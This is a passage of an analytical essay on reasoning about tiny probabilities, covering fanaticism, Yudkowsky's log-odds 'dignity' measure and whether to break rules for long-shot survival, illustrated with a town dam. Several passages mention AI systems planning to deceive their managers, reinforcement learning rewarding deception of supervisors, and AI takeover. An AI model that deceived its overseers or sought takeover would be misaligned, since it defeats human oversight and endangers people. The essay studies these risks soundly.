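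### A group's chance and one person's share

Many small chances can add up to a large one, which people can miss if they ignore small chances. In Kosonen's example, many teams could each try to stop an asteroid by making a small sacrifice. Suppose there are 50,000 teams, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping it. If all of them try, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92 percent. If they all apply Buffon's line, each team ignores its own chance and stays home to avoid the sacrifice, so the asteroid hits.

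Kosonen's remedy is for people to consider whether the group's chance is large enough to count. This makes a large difference in charitable giving. On one estimate Kosonen uses, a gift of $10,000 to AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion, while 100,000 such gifts, totaling $1 billion, lower it by at least 1 in 100,000.

The remedy works only if the contributions are separate chances or add to one another. Kosonen contrasts such contributions with payments to a stranger who promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in another dimension to anyone who pays a small sum. The stranger either has magical powers or doesn't, so if a million people pay, the total cost rises but the chance that any of them benefits is no higher than if one person had paid.

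A single member also can't work out their own contribution from the group's chance alone. Suppose that 200 people repair the dam and together add 0.1 percentage points to its chance of holding. Their average share is 1 in 200,000, or a twentieth of an expected life each. But if the work needs all 200, one absence removes the whole 0.1 points, or ten expected lives. If 150 people could do it equally well, one absence makes no difference. The council that sends out the crews should use the group's figure, while a worker deciding whether to turn up needs to know what difference one more worker makes.

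### A permissive middle position

Most real choices slightly change a probability that may already be large. A voter's candidate might have an even chance of winning, and one more vote raises that chance very slightly. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that people who dislike fanaticism will dislike its conclusions in these cases just as much. A full rejection of fanaticism therefore has to limit the weight given to small changes in probability from any starting point.

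Tarsney proves that this full rejection leads in a circle. Suppose someone always prefers saving one more life for certain to a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving any number of lives. They are shown a wheel with 1,000 equally likely slots, and 1,000 people are saved whichever slot comes up. Each step adds one life to every slot, then takes 1,000 lives from a single slot, a different one each time. They approve each step because it saves one more life for certain, while the loss has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of mattering. After 1,000 steps, every slot has gained and lost 1,000 lives, so they are back at the original wheel despite having judged every step an improvement.

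Someone who maximises expected value would be indifferent at every step, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 lives exactly cancels a sure gain of one life. Tarsney concedes that the circle becomes very long if the person ignores only extremely small changes, but still considers it a serious drawback.

Tail discounting avoids the circle because it limits only some small changes in probability. A cut in the risk of extinction from 50 percent to 49.999 percent lies in the middle of the range, so it counts in full. An upper limit on value also allows some small changes to matter. If humanity already has a very good chance of a future close to the limit, one more life adds almost nothing to it, so even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction can matter more.

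The 2026 book defends a position that Tarsney calls constrained permissivism. On this view, people can rationally put an upper limit on value, as high or as low as they like, and can have no settled preference between some long shots and some certain goods. But they cannot rationally be fanatics without limit, because of the St Petersburg game, or reject fanaticism so completely that their preferences become circular.

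People with unsettled preferences might also seem easy to exploit. Someone with no preference between saving ten lives for certain and a long shot might turn down the ten lives to keep the long shot, then exchange it for saving nine for certain. Tarsney answers that preferences are intentions about future choices, and that people should not follow a plan when another available plan dominates it. Someone who has turned down ten lives must therefore intend to refuse nine. They can choose in line with expected value in any finite list of choices, but cannot intend to do so forever.

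This position avoids the worst results on both sides, but it gives little guidance. Under it, one council could repair the dam and another could evacuate five people, and neither would be irrational.

### How background uncertainty narrows the choice

Tarsney also argues that people who care equally about all lives and judge the world by the total have less freedom in practice, because they are very unsure how good the world is apart from anything they do. Nobody knows how many people and animals have ever lived, or how well their lives went, and Tarsney puts this uncertainty at no less than billions of human lives.

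To see why it matters, pick any total of value that the world might reach. Saving one life for certain makes the difference only if the rest of the world falls short of that total by one life or less. If the possible totals are spread over billions of lives, this is very unlikely. A long shot with a vast prize works only rarely, but when it works it can make up almost any shortfall. It can therefore give a better chance of reaching every total, and dominance then makes it the better option even for people who reject fanaticism. For a vast enough prize, this happens when

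chance of success > certain benefit ÷ spread of the background

where the spread is the width of the middle half of the possible totals. With one certain life and a spread of a billion lives, the chance has to be above roughly one in a billion. When the whole prize is small compared with the spread, dominance closely follows expected value. Both results need a background in which extreme totals are not too rare.

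Wilkinson uses the same mathematics to argue that people who reject fanaticism make absurd choices. Tarsney accepts that distant uncertainty affects the choice and treats the result as guidance.

For very small chances, the result depends on the estimates. Tarsney compares spending $3,500 on preventing extinction with spending it on public health work in poor countries, where it would save about one life. The money spent on preventing extinction has about a 1 in 700 trillion chance of securing a vast future on cautious assumptions, and about a 1 in 290 billion chance on more hopeful ones. Tarsney's threshold lies between the two, though Tarsney thinks a careful analysis would probably favour preventing extinction. Wearing full protective equipment every day would slightly reduce the risk of spreading an unknown pathogen that could end humanity. People who reject expected value may still refuse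 to do so, because the burden is too great for such a tiny reduction in risk.

### The scale of the dam's odds

People who say that a chance is too small to count may have very different numbers in mind, and they often treat even 1 percent as nothing. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many people rated an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm as no worse than a safe one, or would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. These are mistakes, because someone who takes 100 independent risks of 1 percent has a 63 percent chance of suffering at least one harm.

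No record of past forecasts could distinguish a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of success from a 1 in 10⁶⁰ chance. At odds of 1 in 10³⁰, if eight billion people had each made one attempt per second since the universe began, they would together have had about a third of 1 percent chance of even one success. Tarsney mentions odds of this size because Bostrom estimated that a civilisation spread across the stars could support 10⁵² lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10³⁰ is worth 10²⁰ lives in expectation. If the true reduction were 1 in 10⁶⁰, the same effort would be worth almost nothing.

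The dam's odds are much closer to the ordinary case. Repair raises the chance of saving 10,000 lives by 0.1 percentage points, which is ten times Buffon's threshold. Neither the St Petersburg game nor the proposals to ignore small chances give the town any reason to discount that increase.

Ordinary caution could still lead the council to evacuate five people instead. Suppose it values an outcome by the square root of the number of survivors, so that each additional life counts for less. Evacuation then scores about 2.33 and repair 0.2. This council is still a fanatic in the strict sense, because square roots have no upper limit. It would choose the repairs if the town had more than about five million people.

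Tarsney's position allows such caution if the council cares only about its own town. If it cares equally about everyone, its uncertainty about the rest of the world is far larger than the 10,000 lives at stake, and dominance favours repair, which saves more lives in expectation. The council then has a reason to follow expected value even if it makes the choice only once. This reason doesn't support Plan 3, telling the truth and leaving a record, which needs a justification other than the chance of survival, such as conduct value.

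## Dignity measured as the log odds of survival

In his essay of 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky tried to combine the two standards into one. Because his dignity points measure only the odds of survival, a town that adopted them would still repair the dam. It would regard the repair as a gain in dignity, which it can expect to achieve, rather than as a rescue attempt that will probably fail.

Much of the essay explains why Yudkowsky had stopped expecting a rescue. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue what their makers intend. He wrote that the institute had not solved this problem and that other researchers' approaches would not solve it in time. He thought that if one or two cautious companies held back, another would destroy the world about a year later.

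Yudkowsky then described more and less dignified ways to fail. In a more dignified failure, researchers might learn to read enough of an AI system's internal workings to warn managers that it may be planning to deceive them, and the managers might go ahead anyway for reasons that sound sensible. It would be less dignified if researchers tried to produce such a warning but ran out of time, and worse if nobody tried. In discussions published in late 2021, he had already graded safety testing this way. He considered it undignified to train a system on the cases meant to test it, less dignified to carry on after seeing it fail the test, and even less dignified to have no test.

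### Which parts were a joke

Because the essay was posted on April Fool's Day, some readers hoped that Yudkowsky didn't mean it. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at the institute, answered them in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who led the institute, endorsed. According to Bensinger, the only jokes were the title, which announced death with dignity as the institute's new strategy, and the answer to the last question, where Yudkowsky pretends that the whole essay was a joke. The rest was Yudkowsky's honest opinion. Bensinger added that the institute had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity.

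Yudkowsky wrote of doubling humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%", and readers disagreed about what the zeros meant. Bensinger took them to mean a chance too low to estimate, and low enough that a lot of progress might still leave it below 10 percent. He thought one in a billion was far lower than Yudkowsky meant.

Many people working on the same problem were less pessimistic than this, including some at the institute. When Bensinger surveyed researchers in 2021, five from the institute replied, and they put the risk of catastrophe at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. The essay also led a critic to publish *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which argues that Yudkowsky has a history of dramatic, confident beliefs about technology, and that the older ones turned out to be wrong. A poor record is a reason to give his estimate less weight, but it doesn't show what the right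 estimate is.

The institute's outlook had shifted by the end of 2023. It saw a little hope in the wider public discussion that followed ChatGPT's release, and it made government policy one of its main objectives. The near-zero figure is best read as one researcher's view in early 2022, and the unit of measurement does not depend on it.

### The curve behind the points

Yudkowsky pictures humanity's prospects as a point on a "logistic success curve". If b is the log odds of survival in bits, the chance of survival is

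p = 1 / (1 + 2⁻ᵇ)

The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Plotted as log odds, it becomes a straight line, and each one-bit step along it is one dignity point. A point can change the probability of survival by very little or by a lot, depending on the starting probability.

| Chance before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 |
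| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 30% | 46.2% | 16.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

A chance of 0.01 percent can double five times and still round to 0 percent. Each doubling is progress, because the later steps start from where the earlier ones ended. Ten bits would take the town's dam from 0.1 percent to about 50.6 percent. The first bit adds a tenth of a percentage point and the tenth adds nearly 17, but without the other nine, the tenth would also add only about a tenth of a point.

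The measure works only if survival is possible. If the chance were zero, the log odds would be minus infinity, and doubling the odds any number of times would not change that.

One commenter disagreed with most of the essay's factual claims but liked the unit, because it helps people with very different estimates agree about the value of a piece of work. Suppose Yudkowsky puts the risk of doom at 99 percent and the commenter puts it at 20 percent. A research breakthrough that both consider very important then lowers Yudkowsky's estimate to 98 percent and the commenter's to 10 percent. The commenter would say the breakthrough had halved the risk, while Yudkowsky would say it had barely changed it. In log odds of survival, their estimates have moved by similar amounts, 1.17 bits for the commenter and 1.01 for Yudkowsky.

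Another reader compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 makes a guess at the whole combination ten times as likely to succeed, which is about 3.3 bits of progress whether the lock has three dials or ten. The comparison works only while a guess is still unlikely to succeed. Learning the last digit also provides about 3.3 bits of information, but it raises the chance of success from 10 percent to 100 percent, where the log odds are infinite.

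A third reader gave conditions under which the same work always earns the same number of points. In terms of the dam, suppose that it holds if its strength exceeds the force of the flood, T. The crews can raise its average strength, μ, but its actual strength varies around that average. If the variation follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution, and s measures its spread, then

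Chance that the dam holds = 1 / (1 + e^(−(μ − T)/s))

Natural log odds = (μ − T)/s

Each extra unit of strength adds 1/s to the natural log odds, or about 1.44/s bits, however large the flood is. Two engineers who disagree about the flood's size could therefore agree on how many points a repair is worth.

The number of bits a project adds depends on the shape of the uncertainty. If the dam's strength followed a normal distribution, strengthening it by one standard deviation would add about 4.2 bits to a chance of 0.1 percent, but only 2.4 bits to a chance of 50 percent. Bits are a convenient unit for comparing estimates, but nobody knows which shape fits a problem like AI alignment, so people who start from different odds may disagree about how many bits a project would add.

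### When points and probability disagree

Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so for one decision with known probabilities, the two measures always rank plans in the same order. For example, the town's untested scheme loses one point on the careful estimate and would gain 5.7 on its author's estimate. The town and the author would have the same dispute if they used probabilities instead.

The rankings can differ when someone adds up gains from separate problems. Suppose a regional council is responsible for two towns of 10,000 people, each below its own dam. It can raise one dam's chance of holding from 0.01 to 0.02 percent, or the other's from 30 to about 46 percent. Each improvement is one bit, but the first saves one life in expectation and the second saves about 1,615. A council that counted bits would have no preference between them. If it could get two bits at the first dam for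 the same cost, it would choose that and save three lives in expectation instead of about 1,615.

Yudkowsky applied the measure to a single problem, humanity's survival, so this mistake doesn't follow from his definition, but people can make a similar one when they add up the points for projects that address the same problem. Suppose that each of two projects alone would double the dam's 0.1 percent chance of surviving, a gain of about one bit. If the dam holds only when two parts both hold, and each project doubles the chance for one part, the projects together raise the dam's chance to about 0.4 percent, a gain of two bits. If each project instead creates a separate way for the dam to survive, together they raise the chance to only 0.3 percent, a gain of about 1.6 bits. Adding points is therefore accurate when projects multiply the odds, but it overstates the total when they are alternatives.

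The measures can also differ when people trade survival against other goods. If the council decided that a dignity point was always worth ten other lives, that rate would be about right for a dam at 0.1 percent and badly wrong for one at 30 percent. The council would give up ten lives to go from 99 to 99.5 percent, the same as to go from 50 to 67, then ten more to go from 99.5 to 99.75, and so on without end.

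Yudkowsky writes that he fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50 percent, and that he now takes more time off. This makes sense if the aim is to raise the probability of survival, because the same small gain in log odds adds about 250 times as much probability at 50 percent as at 0.1 percent. Someone who valued dignity points for themselves would think a point worth the same effort at any odds, and would have no reason other than exhaustion to ease off. So Yudkowsky seems to value the points for the probability they add, though he counts them in log odds.

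### Refusing to look at the dam

A commenter raised a further objection, which applies when people are unsure what the chance of survival is. Suppose that a fair coin decides whether humanity's chance of survival is 0.1 percent or 1 percent. The overall chance is then 0.55 percent, which is better than a flat 0.5 percent. But someone who averages the log odds of the two possible chances would rank the coin flip below the flat 0.5 percent.

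| Prospect | Overall chance | Log odds of the overall chance | Average of the log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 0.5% | 0.5% | −7.64 bits | −7.64 bits |
| Even lottery between 0.1% and 1% | 0.55% | −7.50 bits | −8.30 bits |

The average of −8.30 bits corresponds to a fixed chance of about 0.32 percent. A person who maximises average log odds would therefore accept a fixed 0.4 percent chance in place of the lottery, even though this reduces humanity's overall chance of survival by more than a quarter.

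This is because the log-odds function is concave below one half, so the average of its values at two points is lower than its value at their midpoint. (The commenter mistakenly called the logarithm convex, but the calculation was right.) Above one half, the function is convex and the preference reverses. For example, an even lottery between 85 and 95 percent has higher average log odds than a flat 90 percent.

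When the chance of success is below one half, a person with this preference avoids information. Suppose the town's engineers think the dam is equally likely to have a 0.1 percent or a 1 percent chance of holding, and they could find out which by inspecting it. Inspecting the dam wouldn't weaken it, but it would lower the average log odds from −7.50 to −8.30 bits, so the engineers would refuse even if the inspection were free.

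They would refuse the inspection even if it helped. Suppose it let the crews double their chance after bad news, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The overall chance would rise from 0.55 to 0.6 percent, but the average log odds would still fall, to about −7.80 bits.

By the same measure, the town would choose steady repair over the survey, which had a 2 percent chance of raising the dam's chance of survival to 20 percent. Steady repair gains one bit, while the survey gains an average of only 0.16 bits, even though the survey adds more to the dam's overall chance of survival.

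The objector called this kind of goal incoherent because it conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized. In that theory, only the overall chance of each final outcome matters, not whether people learn the result in one stage or two. If the only outcomes are survival and extinction, a plan's expected value is a straight line in p, the chance of survival. Any goal that curves in p will sometimes rank a two-stage lottery differently from a one-stage lottery with the same overall chance.

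People can avoid the problem by calculating the overall chance before taking the logarithm. This gives the survey 2.3 points and steady repair one, which is the right order. The objector accepted that anyone who chooses between plans this way is simply maximising the chance of success. Another commenter observed that a unit of measurement need not be a measure of value. People count their wealth in dollars without thinking that every dollar is worth the same to them.

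### Betting a fraction of the bankroll

A reply in the same thread defended playing for log odds over short periods by comparing it to careful gamblers staking only part of their money. *The Kelly Criterion*, a page of Stanford University notes, explains the idea with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. A player has $100 and can bet 300 times. Betting $1 each time earns her $60 on average. She can do much better by maximising the expected logarithm of her wealth, a method Bernoulli found centuries ago and John Larry Kelly Jr. rediscovered in 1956. For this coin, that means staking a fifth of her money on every bet. If she wins the expected 180 times, she ends with about $42,000.

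Betting everything each time would give her an even higher average result, but she would end with nothing unless she won all 300 bets. The chance of that is about 3 in 10⁶⁷.

The reply gives three conditions under which survival resembles this game: people expect more opportunities to improve the log odds later, they don't expect any single opportunity to add a large amount of probability, and further gains matter less beyond some point, because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. Under these conditions, people should aim at the probability of survival in the long run and use log odds to choose each step, at least until the probability has risen past the flat lower part of the curve.

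A version of the dam case with invented numbers tests this. Each month the crews can do steady work, which doubles the odds that the dam will hold, or try a risky method. The risky method has an even chance of multiplying the odds by five and an even chance of destroying the dam. The odds start at 1 to 999, and the flood comes after the last month.

| Months left | Steady work every month | Risky method once, steady work otherwise |
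|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 7 | 11.4% | 12.1% |
| 8 | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 36.0% |

With one month left, the risky method gives the better chance. While the chance is tiny, it grows in proportion to the odds, and half of a fivefold gain is more than a doubling. Steady work every month is best with eight months or more left, but not with seven. With eight months, it can raise the dam's chance of survival into the steep part of the curve, where another fivefold gain in the odds no longer multiplies the chance by five. A crew that maximised average log odds would choose steady work in every row, even where it isn't best, because that measure gives an infinite penalty to any chance of certain destruction.

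The objector had a good answer to the comparison, which was that people who really expect to gain many bits later should already have a high estimate today. If the town knows that it has ten months of steady work ahead, its chance of survival is already 50.6 percent. The 0.1 percent figure applies only if the crews stop. An overall estimate near zero therefore already includes the good work that people expect to do.

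This weakens the analogy for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky was in 2022. He expected a handful of projects to add a few bits, followed by more bad news and then extinction. On that forecast humanity never leaves the flat part of the curve, like the crew with one month left. His case for steady work then depends on the reply's second condition, that nobody is offering a risky method that would really multiply the odds. He did believe this, and the essay also argues that desperate schemes almost never work in a field like AI.

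The bankroll comparison is also limited because, as a commenter on *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* points out, Kelly's rule gives any player the fastest long-run growth but maximises expected utility only for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, however many bets there are. Someone who valued every dollar equally would stake everything each time, despite the near certainty of ruin. For survival, caution is worthwhile because the probability can't exceed 100 percent, and only for people with some prospect of getting near that ceiling.

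The objector still considered log odds a useful guide to the next step, and compared their use to WalkSAT, a computer program that solves a puzzle with many constraints by changing one thing at a time to reduce the number of broken constraints. A solution that breaks even one is worthless, but the program uses the count to choose its next change. Similarly, a town whose chance of survival looks stuck at zero can use points to tell whether this week's repair helped. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts, for the sake of argument, the aim of raising the log odds and disputes only whether thinking about dignity is a good way to pursue it.

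### Whether dignified conduct tracks survival

Yudkowsky defines dignity as the log odds of survival, but he tells readers to rely on their ordinary sense of what is dignified because he thinks it gives the same answers faster. He uses that sense to reject comforting assumptions and lies told for a good cause. This shortcut works only if conduct that looks dignified usually improves the odds.

In ordinary life, dignity and survival can conflict. A commenter gave the example of patients who ask doctors not to resuscitate them because they want to die on their own terms. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky uses "dignity" in its normal sense, for conduct worthy of respect, and claims that a civilisation's effort to survive is what deserves respect.

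Some of the conduct he praises appears to achieve nothing, such as a warning that managers ignore. The warning can still earn points if there was some chance, when it was given, that they would listen. The same is true of the town's Plan 3, telling the truth and leaving a record, which has so far been assumed not to change the odds. If honesty had a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing in outside engineers who could raise the dam's chance to 50 percent, Plan 3 would be worth about 0.07 points.

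Other examples in the essay fit the formula less well. Yudkowsky counts it as more dignified if the careful companies stop and a careless one destroys the world a year later. Under the formula, this earns points only if the extra year gives someone a chance to prevent the disaster. If it doesn't, humanity's odds are the same, and he can only be praising the companies' decision to stop for its conduct value.

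Yudkowsky gives a general reason to expect good conduct and survival to go together. Everyone's picture of advanced AI is bound to be wrong somewhere, and the problem might turn out to be easier than people thought. Humanity could use this luck only if people had already done serious research, kept an accurate view of their situation and remained able to trust one another. He warns that surprises more often make a hard problem harder.

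Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued against him in *Success without dignity* (2023). Karnofsky imagined a future with almost no dignity, in which the fields devoted to AI catastrophe grow no larger and produce no surprising insights. He thought the chance of avoiding an AI takeover would still be more than 10 percent. AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align, and people could then use large numbers of them to find a lasting solution, demonstrate the danger convincingly enough that governments act, or secure computer systems well enough to contain more capable AI.

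Karnofsky thinks most successful human projects look messy up close, and gives the eradication of smallpox as an example. He compares society's precautions to a bed net with large holes, which may still keep out the mosquito that carries malaria.

This optimism rested partly on how developers trained AI in early 2023. They mostly taught models to predict text and used very little reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that can reward a system for deceiving the people who supervise it. Karnofsky guessed that this would change for the worse, and developers have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training. That weakens one reason for the estimate, though the argument about messy success doesn't depend on it.

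If Karnofsky is right, most of the futures in which humanity survives may be undignified ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of futures are undignified and 5 percent are dignified, and that humanity survives in half of the dignified ones. If it also survives in 10 percent of the undignified futures, about 79 percent of the futures with survivors are undignified. If it survives in only 0.1 percent of the undignified futures, that share falls below 4 percent. Yudkowsky's claim that survivors would mostly be people who had faced reality therefore depends on his view that humanity would almost never survive by luck alone.

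Dignified conduct would be valuable in either case. With the 10 percent figure, it raises the chance of survival from 10 to 50 percent, which is worth about 3.2 points. Karnofsky wrote that "We aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve", but he didn't conclude that people could relax. At 10 percent, one more bit adds about eight percentage points to the chance of survival.

Karnofsky disagrees more sharply about which conduct helps. People who think that only a miracle can save humanity tend to value little besides brilliant research, and he suspects that some of them hold this view partly because they dislike other kinds of work. He would also count good relations with regulators, a good public reputation and skill at communicating as helpful. He reluctantly allows that some useful actions could be right even if they make discussion among researchers less open or less accurate.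 Such actions would go against Yudkowsky's feeling for dignity, but any that improve the odds of survival, as Karnofsky thinks some might, would count as dignified under the log-odds formula.

A reader replied to Karnofsky that a good outcome needs more than the absence of a catastrophe. The reader argued that people who introduce powerful technologies, such as social media, have rarely foreseen their effects, and that societies have not become better at dealing with the results. Humanity would therefore have to get much better at cooperating, which is unlikely to happen by luck. The reader agreed that such general patterns are weak evidence compared with detailed arguments about how hard alignment is.

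In one of the later, more optimistic replies, a reader argued that language models had learned human values from ordinary text much more easily than expected. Another reader answered that a model trained on human writing also picks up ambition and competitiveness, and that people with unchecked power have usually misused it. Understanding human values is different from caring about them, so the fact that models learn them easily is only limited evidence that such systems would be safe.

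After xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, a commenter in another discussion argued that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. Yudkowsky had written in 2022 as though humanity would get only one attempt. The commenter thought alignment was on track but credited much of this to safety researchers, and expected terrible results if they all stopped. If developers do get many attempts, honest reports of failure become more valuable, because each report can improve the next attempt. A developer that hid its failures would then be lowering humanity's odds of survival as well as behaving badly.

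## Assuming the luck a plan needs, and breaking rules to win

People who think they get only one attempt, and that it will almost certainly fail, may want to stake everything on the one scheme that seems able to work. In the town below the dam, the author of the untested scheme could argue for it like this:

1. Either the scheme can work or it can't.
2. If it can't, the town is lost whatever anyone does.
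3. The town's choice therefore matters only if the scheme can work.
4. If the scheme can work, adopting it is the best choice.
5. The town should therefore adopt it, and act as if it will work.

In his 2022 essay, Yudkowsky answers an imagined reader who argues this way about a scheme to save humanity from AI.

### Where the argument goes wrong

Step 3 does follow from step 2, by the same principle as playing to an out. If every option leads to the same result in a particular case, that case can't affect which option is best.

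Step 2 is the weak point, because the dam might hold for some other reason. Suppose the scheme's author has a 1 percent chance of being right, and that the scheme works 5 percent of the time if the author is right and never otherwise. Its overall chance is then 0.05 percent. Steady repair gives the dam a 0.2 percent chance whether or not the author is right.

| Plan | If the author is right (1% chance) | If the author is wrong (99% chance) | Overall chance that the dam holds |
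|---|---|---|---|
| Steady repair | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Untested scheme | 5% | 0% | 0.05% |

If the author is right, the scheme saves an average of 480 more people than repair. The chance of that is only 1 percent, so it adds 4.8 expected survivors. If the author is wrong, which is 99 percent likely, the town loses the 20 people repair would have saved on average, which subtracts 19.8 expected survivors. Overall, the scheme leaves an average of 15 fewer survivors than repair.

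The scheme's chance of success is 0.05 percent, only a quarter of the repairs' 0.2 percent. Anyone who accepts Step 2 because 0.2 percent is close to zero therefore has to round the scheme's chance down to zero too. If repair really had no chance when the author was wrong, the argument would work, and the scheme would be the better choice, with a 0.05 percent chance against 0.002 percent for repair.

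"Lost anyway" also leaves out people whom the scheme would harm. Suppose the scheme needs the town's only bus, which could otherwise take five people out of the valley. Those five are not lost anyway, and the scheme will almost certainly kill them.

The end of step 5 contains a separate mistake. Suppose the town had good reason to adopt the scheme and didn't need the bus for it. If the council then acted as if the scheme would work, it would leave the bus parked, even though the scheme would probably fail and the bus could save five people. The cases in which the scheme fails may determine whether to use the bus even if they are irrelevant to whether to adopt the scheme.

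Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* distinguishes unlikely things that are merely comfortable to assume from things that have to go right for anyone to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several unlikely things to happen, and Ladish thinks people can reasonably work on one of them without expecting the others to happen. If a town's dam holds only when both its gate and its wall hold, a crew choosing between two ways to mend the wall can ignore the cases where the gate fails. But the town council can't ignore those cases when it chooses between mending the wall and evacuating people, because evacuation still saves lives if the gate fails.

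### How assumptions add up

Yudkowsky also objects, on more practical grounds, that people rarely stop at one assumption. Each time something unwelcome seems true, they reason that they are doomed if it is, so they may as well assume it isn't. Soon they are planning for a situation that almost certainly isn't real.

Suppose the scheme works only if five things all happen, each with an independent chance of 20 percent. The chance of all five is

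0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about 0.03 percent. With three assumptions the chance would be 0.8 percent, which is still better than steady repair. With a fourth it falls to 0.16 percent, which is worse than repair, and with the fifth it is worse than having no plan. Someone who dismisses each doubt separately won't notice when the scheme stops being worth trying.

The figure is higher if the assumptions tend to be true together. If the first has a 20 percent chance and each of the others has a 60 percent chance given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 2.6 percent. People therefore need to estimate each assumption's chance given the ones they have already made.

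Yudkowsky wrote that if there were a sound argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, people could use it exactly once. This is a good warning, but it doesn't always hold, because what matters is the product of the assumptions' probabilities. Three assumptions with a 20 percent chance each give a product of 0.8 percent, which is better than a single assumption with a chance of one in 10,000.

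One reader of the essay illustrated the habit with an imaginary person who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. As the evidence against time travel grows, this person keeps making plans that are sensible only if time travel is possible. Someone willing to give up that assumption might have invented a flying car instead.

### What the survivors probably did

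Yudkowsky also argues that the scheme's author misunderstands how people survive at long odds. He expects most survivors to be people whose steady work let them use luck they hadn't foreseen. The specific lucky event a scheme needs is much less likely than a lucky event of some kind.

The dam figures support his view. If 10,000 towns facing these odds repaired their dams and another 10,000 tried the scheme, about 20 of the first group would survive and about five of the second. But the numbers were chosen to make unforeseen luck more likely than the luck the scheme needs. If people had listed every possible solution to a problem and ruled out all but one, most survivors would be people who had bet on the remaining one. Yudkowsky claims that AI alignment is different because people understand it too poorly to make such a list.

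His last reply is that desperate schemes take people and money away from work that might have prepared others to use good luck. This is why the untested scheme leaves the dam with half the chance it would have with no plan. If visitors with their own tools tried it while the crews continued their repairs, and neither group got in the other's way, the dam's chance would rise to nearly 0.25 percent and the scheme would be worth five expected lives. Yudkowsky accepted this kind of long shot. When a commenter proposed reviving strategies rejected as too risky, he answered that he was much more cheerful about ones that don't destroy the remaining hope when they fail.

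A reader of Ladish's essay added that a plan that does great damage is much easier to invent than one that solves the problem. Encouraging people to try bold schemes therefore helps only if it produces many good plans for each dangerous one. Ladish thought the concern was legitimate, but replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out.

### The price of a wrong

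Desperate people may also consider lying, stealing or doing other wrongs for the cause. Let W be the cost of the wrong, in the same units as V, the value of success. It includes the harm to the victims and any further weight that people give to the wrong itself (those who would never do it can treat W as infinite). The act then passes the maximiser's test if

(p₁ − p₀) × V > W

where p₁ and p₀ are the chances of success with and without the act. The table shows how large a gain would justify a wrong that costs the equivalent of 1,000 lives.

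| What is at stake | V | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| The town | 10,000 lives | 10 percentage points |
| Everyone alive | 8 billion lives | 1 in 8 million |
| Bostrom's estimate of future lives on Earth | 10¹⁶ lives | 1 in 10 trillion |

In the town, poor odds protect the rule against large wrongs. If the dam has at most a 0.2 percent chance of working even with the wrongful act, the act can't save more than 20 expected lives, and that gain can't justify a wrong whose harm exceeds 20 lives. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the same limit is 20 trillion lives, which rules out very few wrongs. For someone who follows expected value and puts no limit on V, no odds are poor enough to protect the rule.

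Yudkowsky's essay seems at first to rely on the poor odds. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes, and he asks why anyone would break their moral rules if the world won't be saved anyway. If his argument is that the chance of success is too small to justify breaking the rules, it works only when V is limited. Someone who would tell a serious lie if it were certain to save the town can consistently refuse to tell it if it would raise the chance of saving the town by only a tenth of a percentage point.

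His main argument is that no extreme and unethical act would save the world in real life, and he says he would do such a thing only if it really would. Most of his reasons concern trust. A group that lied about how much hope there was might attract money and supporters. But if a real chance appeared later, the group would need those supporters to understand the situation and act quickly. They would have a false picture of it and no reason to believe the people who had deceived them.

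An example with invented numbers shows how easily a lie meant to save the dam can do harm instead. The council tells the crews that the dam is nearly safe, so more of them stay at work, and the chance that it holds rises from 0.2 to 0.22 percent. If the crews discover the lie, half of them leave and the chance falls to 0.1 percent. The lie therefore helps only if the risk of discovery is below one in six, and that threshold is lower still if we count the people who would have fled without the lie. A council that badly wants the lie to work is likely to misjudge that risk.

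### Whether a gain of one in 100,000 is enough

The commenter rank-biserial, some of whose replies to Yudkowsky appear in *All of rank-biserial's Comments + Replies*, disagreed. The commenter argued that dignity exists only in human minds and is worthless if humanity dies out, so people should break moral rules to improve humanity's odds of survival by about 1 in 100,000.

Another reader asked whether this meant probability or log odds. With eight billion people now alive, adding 1 in 100,000 to the probability of survival would save 80,000 lives in expectation. Adding the same number to the natural log odds, starting from a 0.1 percent chance, would save about 80. Either gain could outweigh many wrongs, and if future people count, it could outweigh almost any wrong.

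Readers replied that people misjudge such gains, often so badly that they mistake a loss for a gain, and that believing one has found an exception is a sign of having made this mistake. Suppose rule-breaking schemes lower the chance of success by 0.05 percentage points on average. Suppose also that their true effects vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and that people's estimates are off by about as much. If both follow a normal distribution, the best guess lies halfway between the average effect and the estimate:

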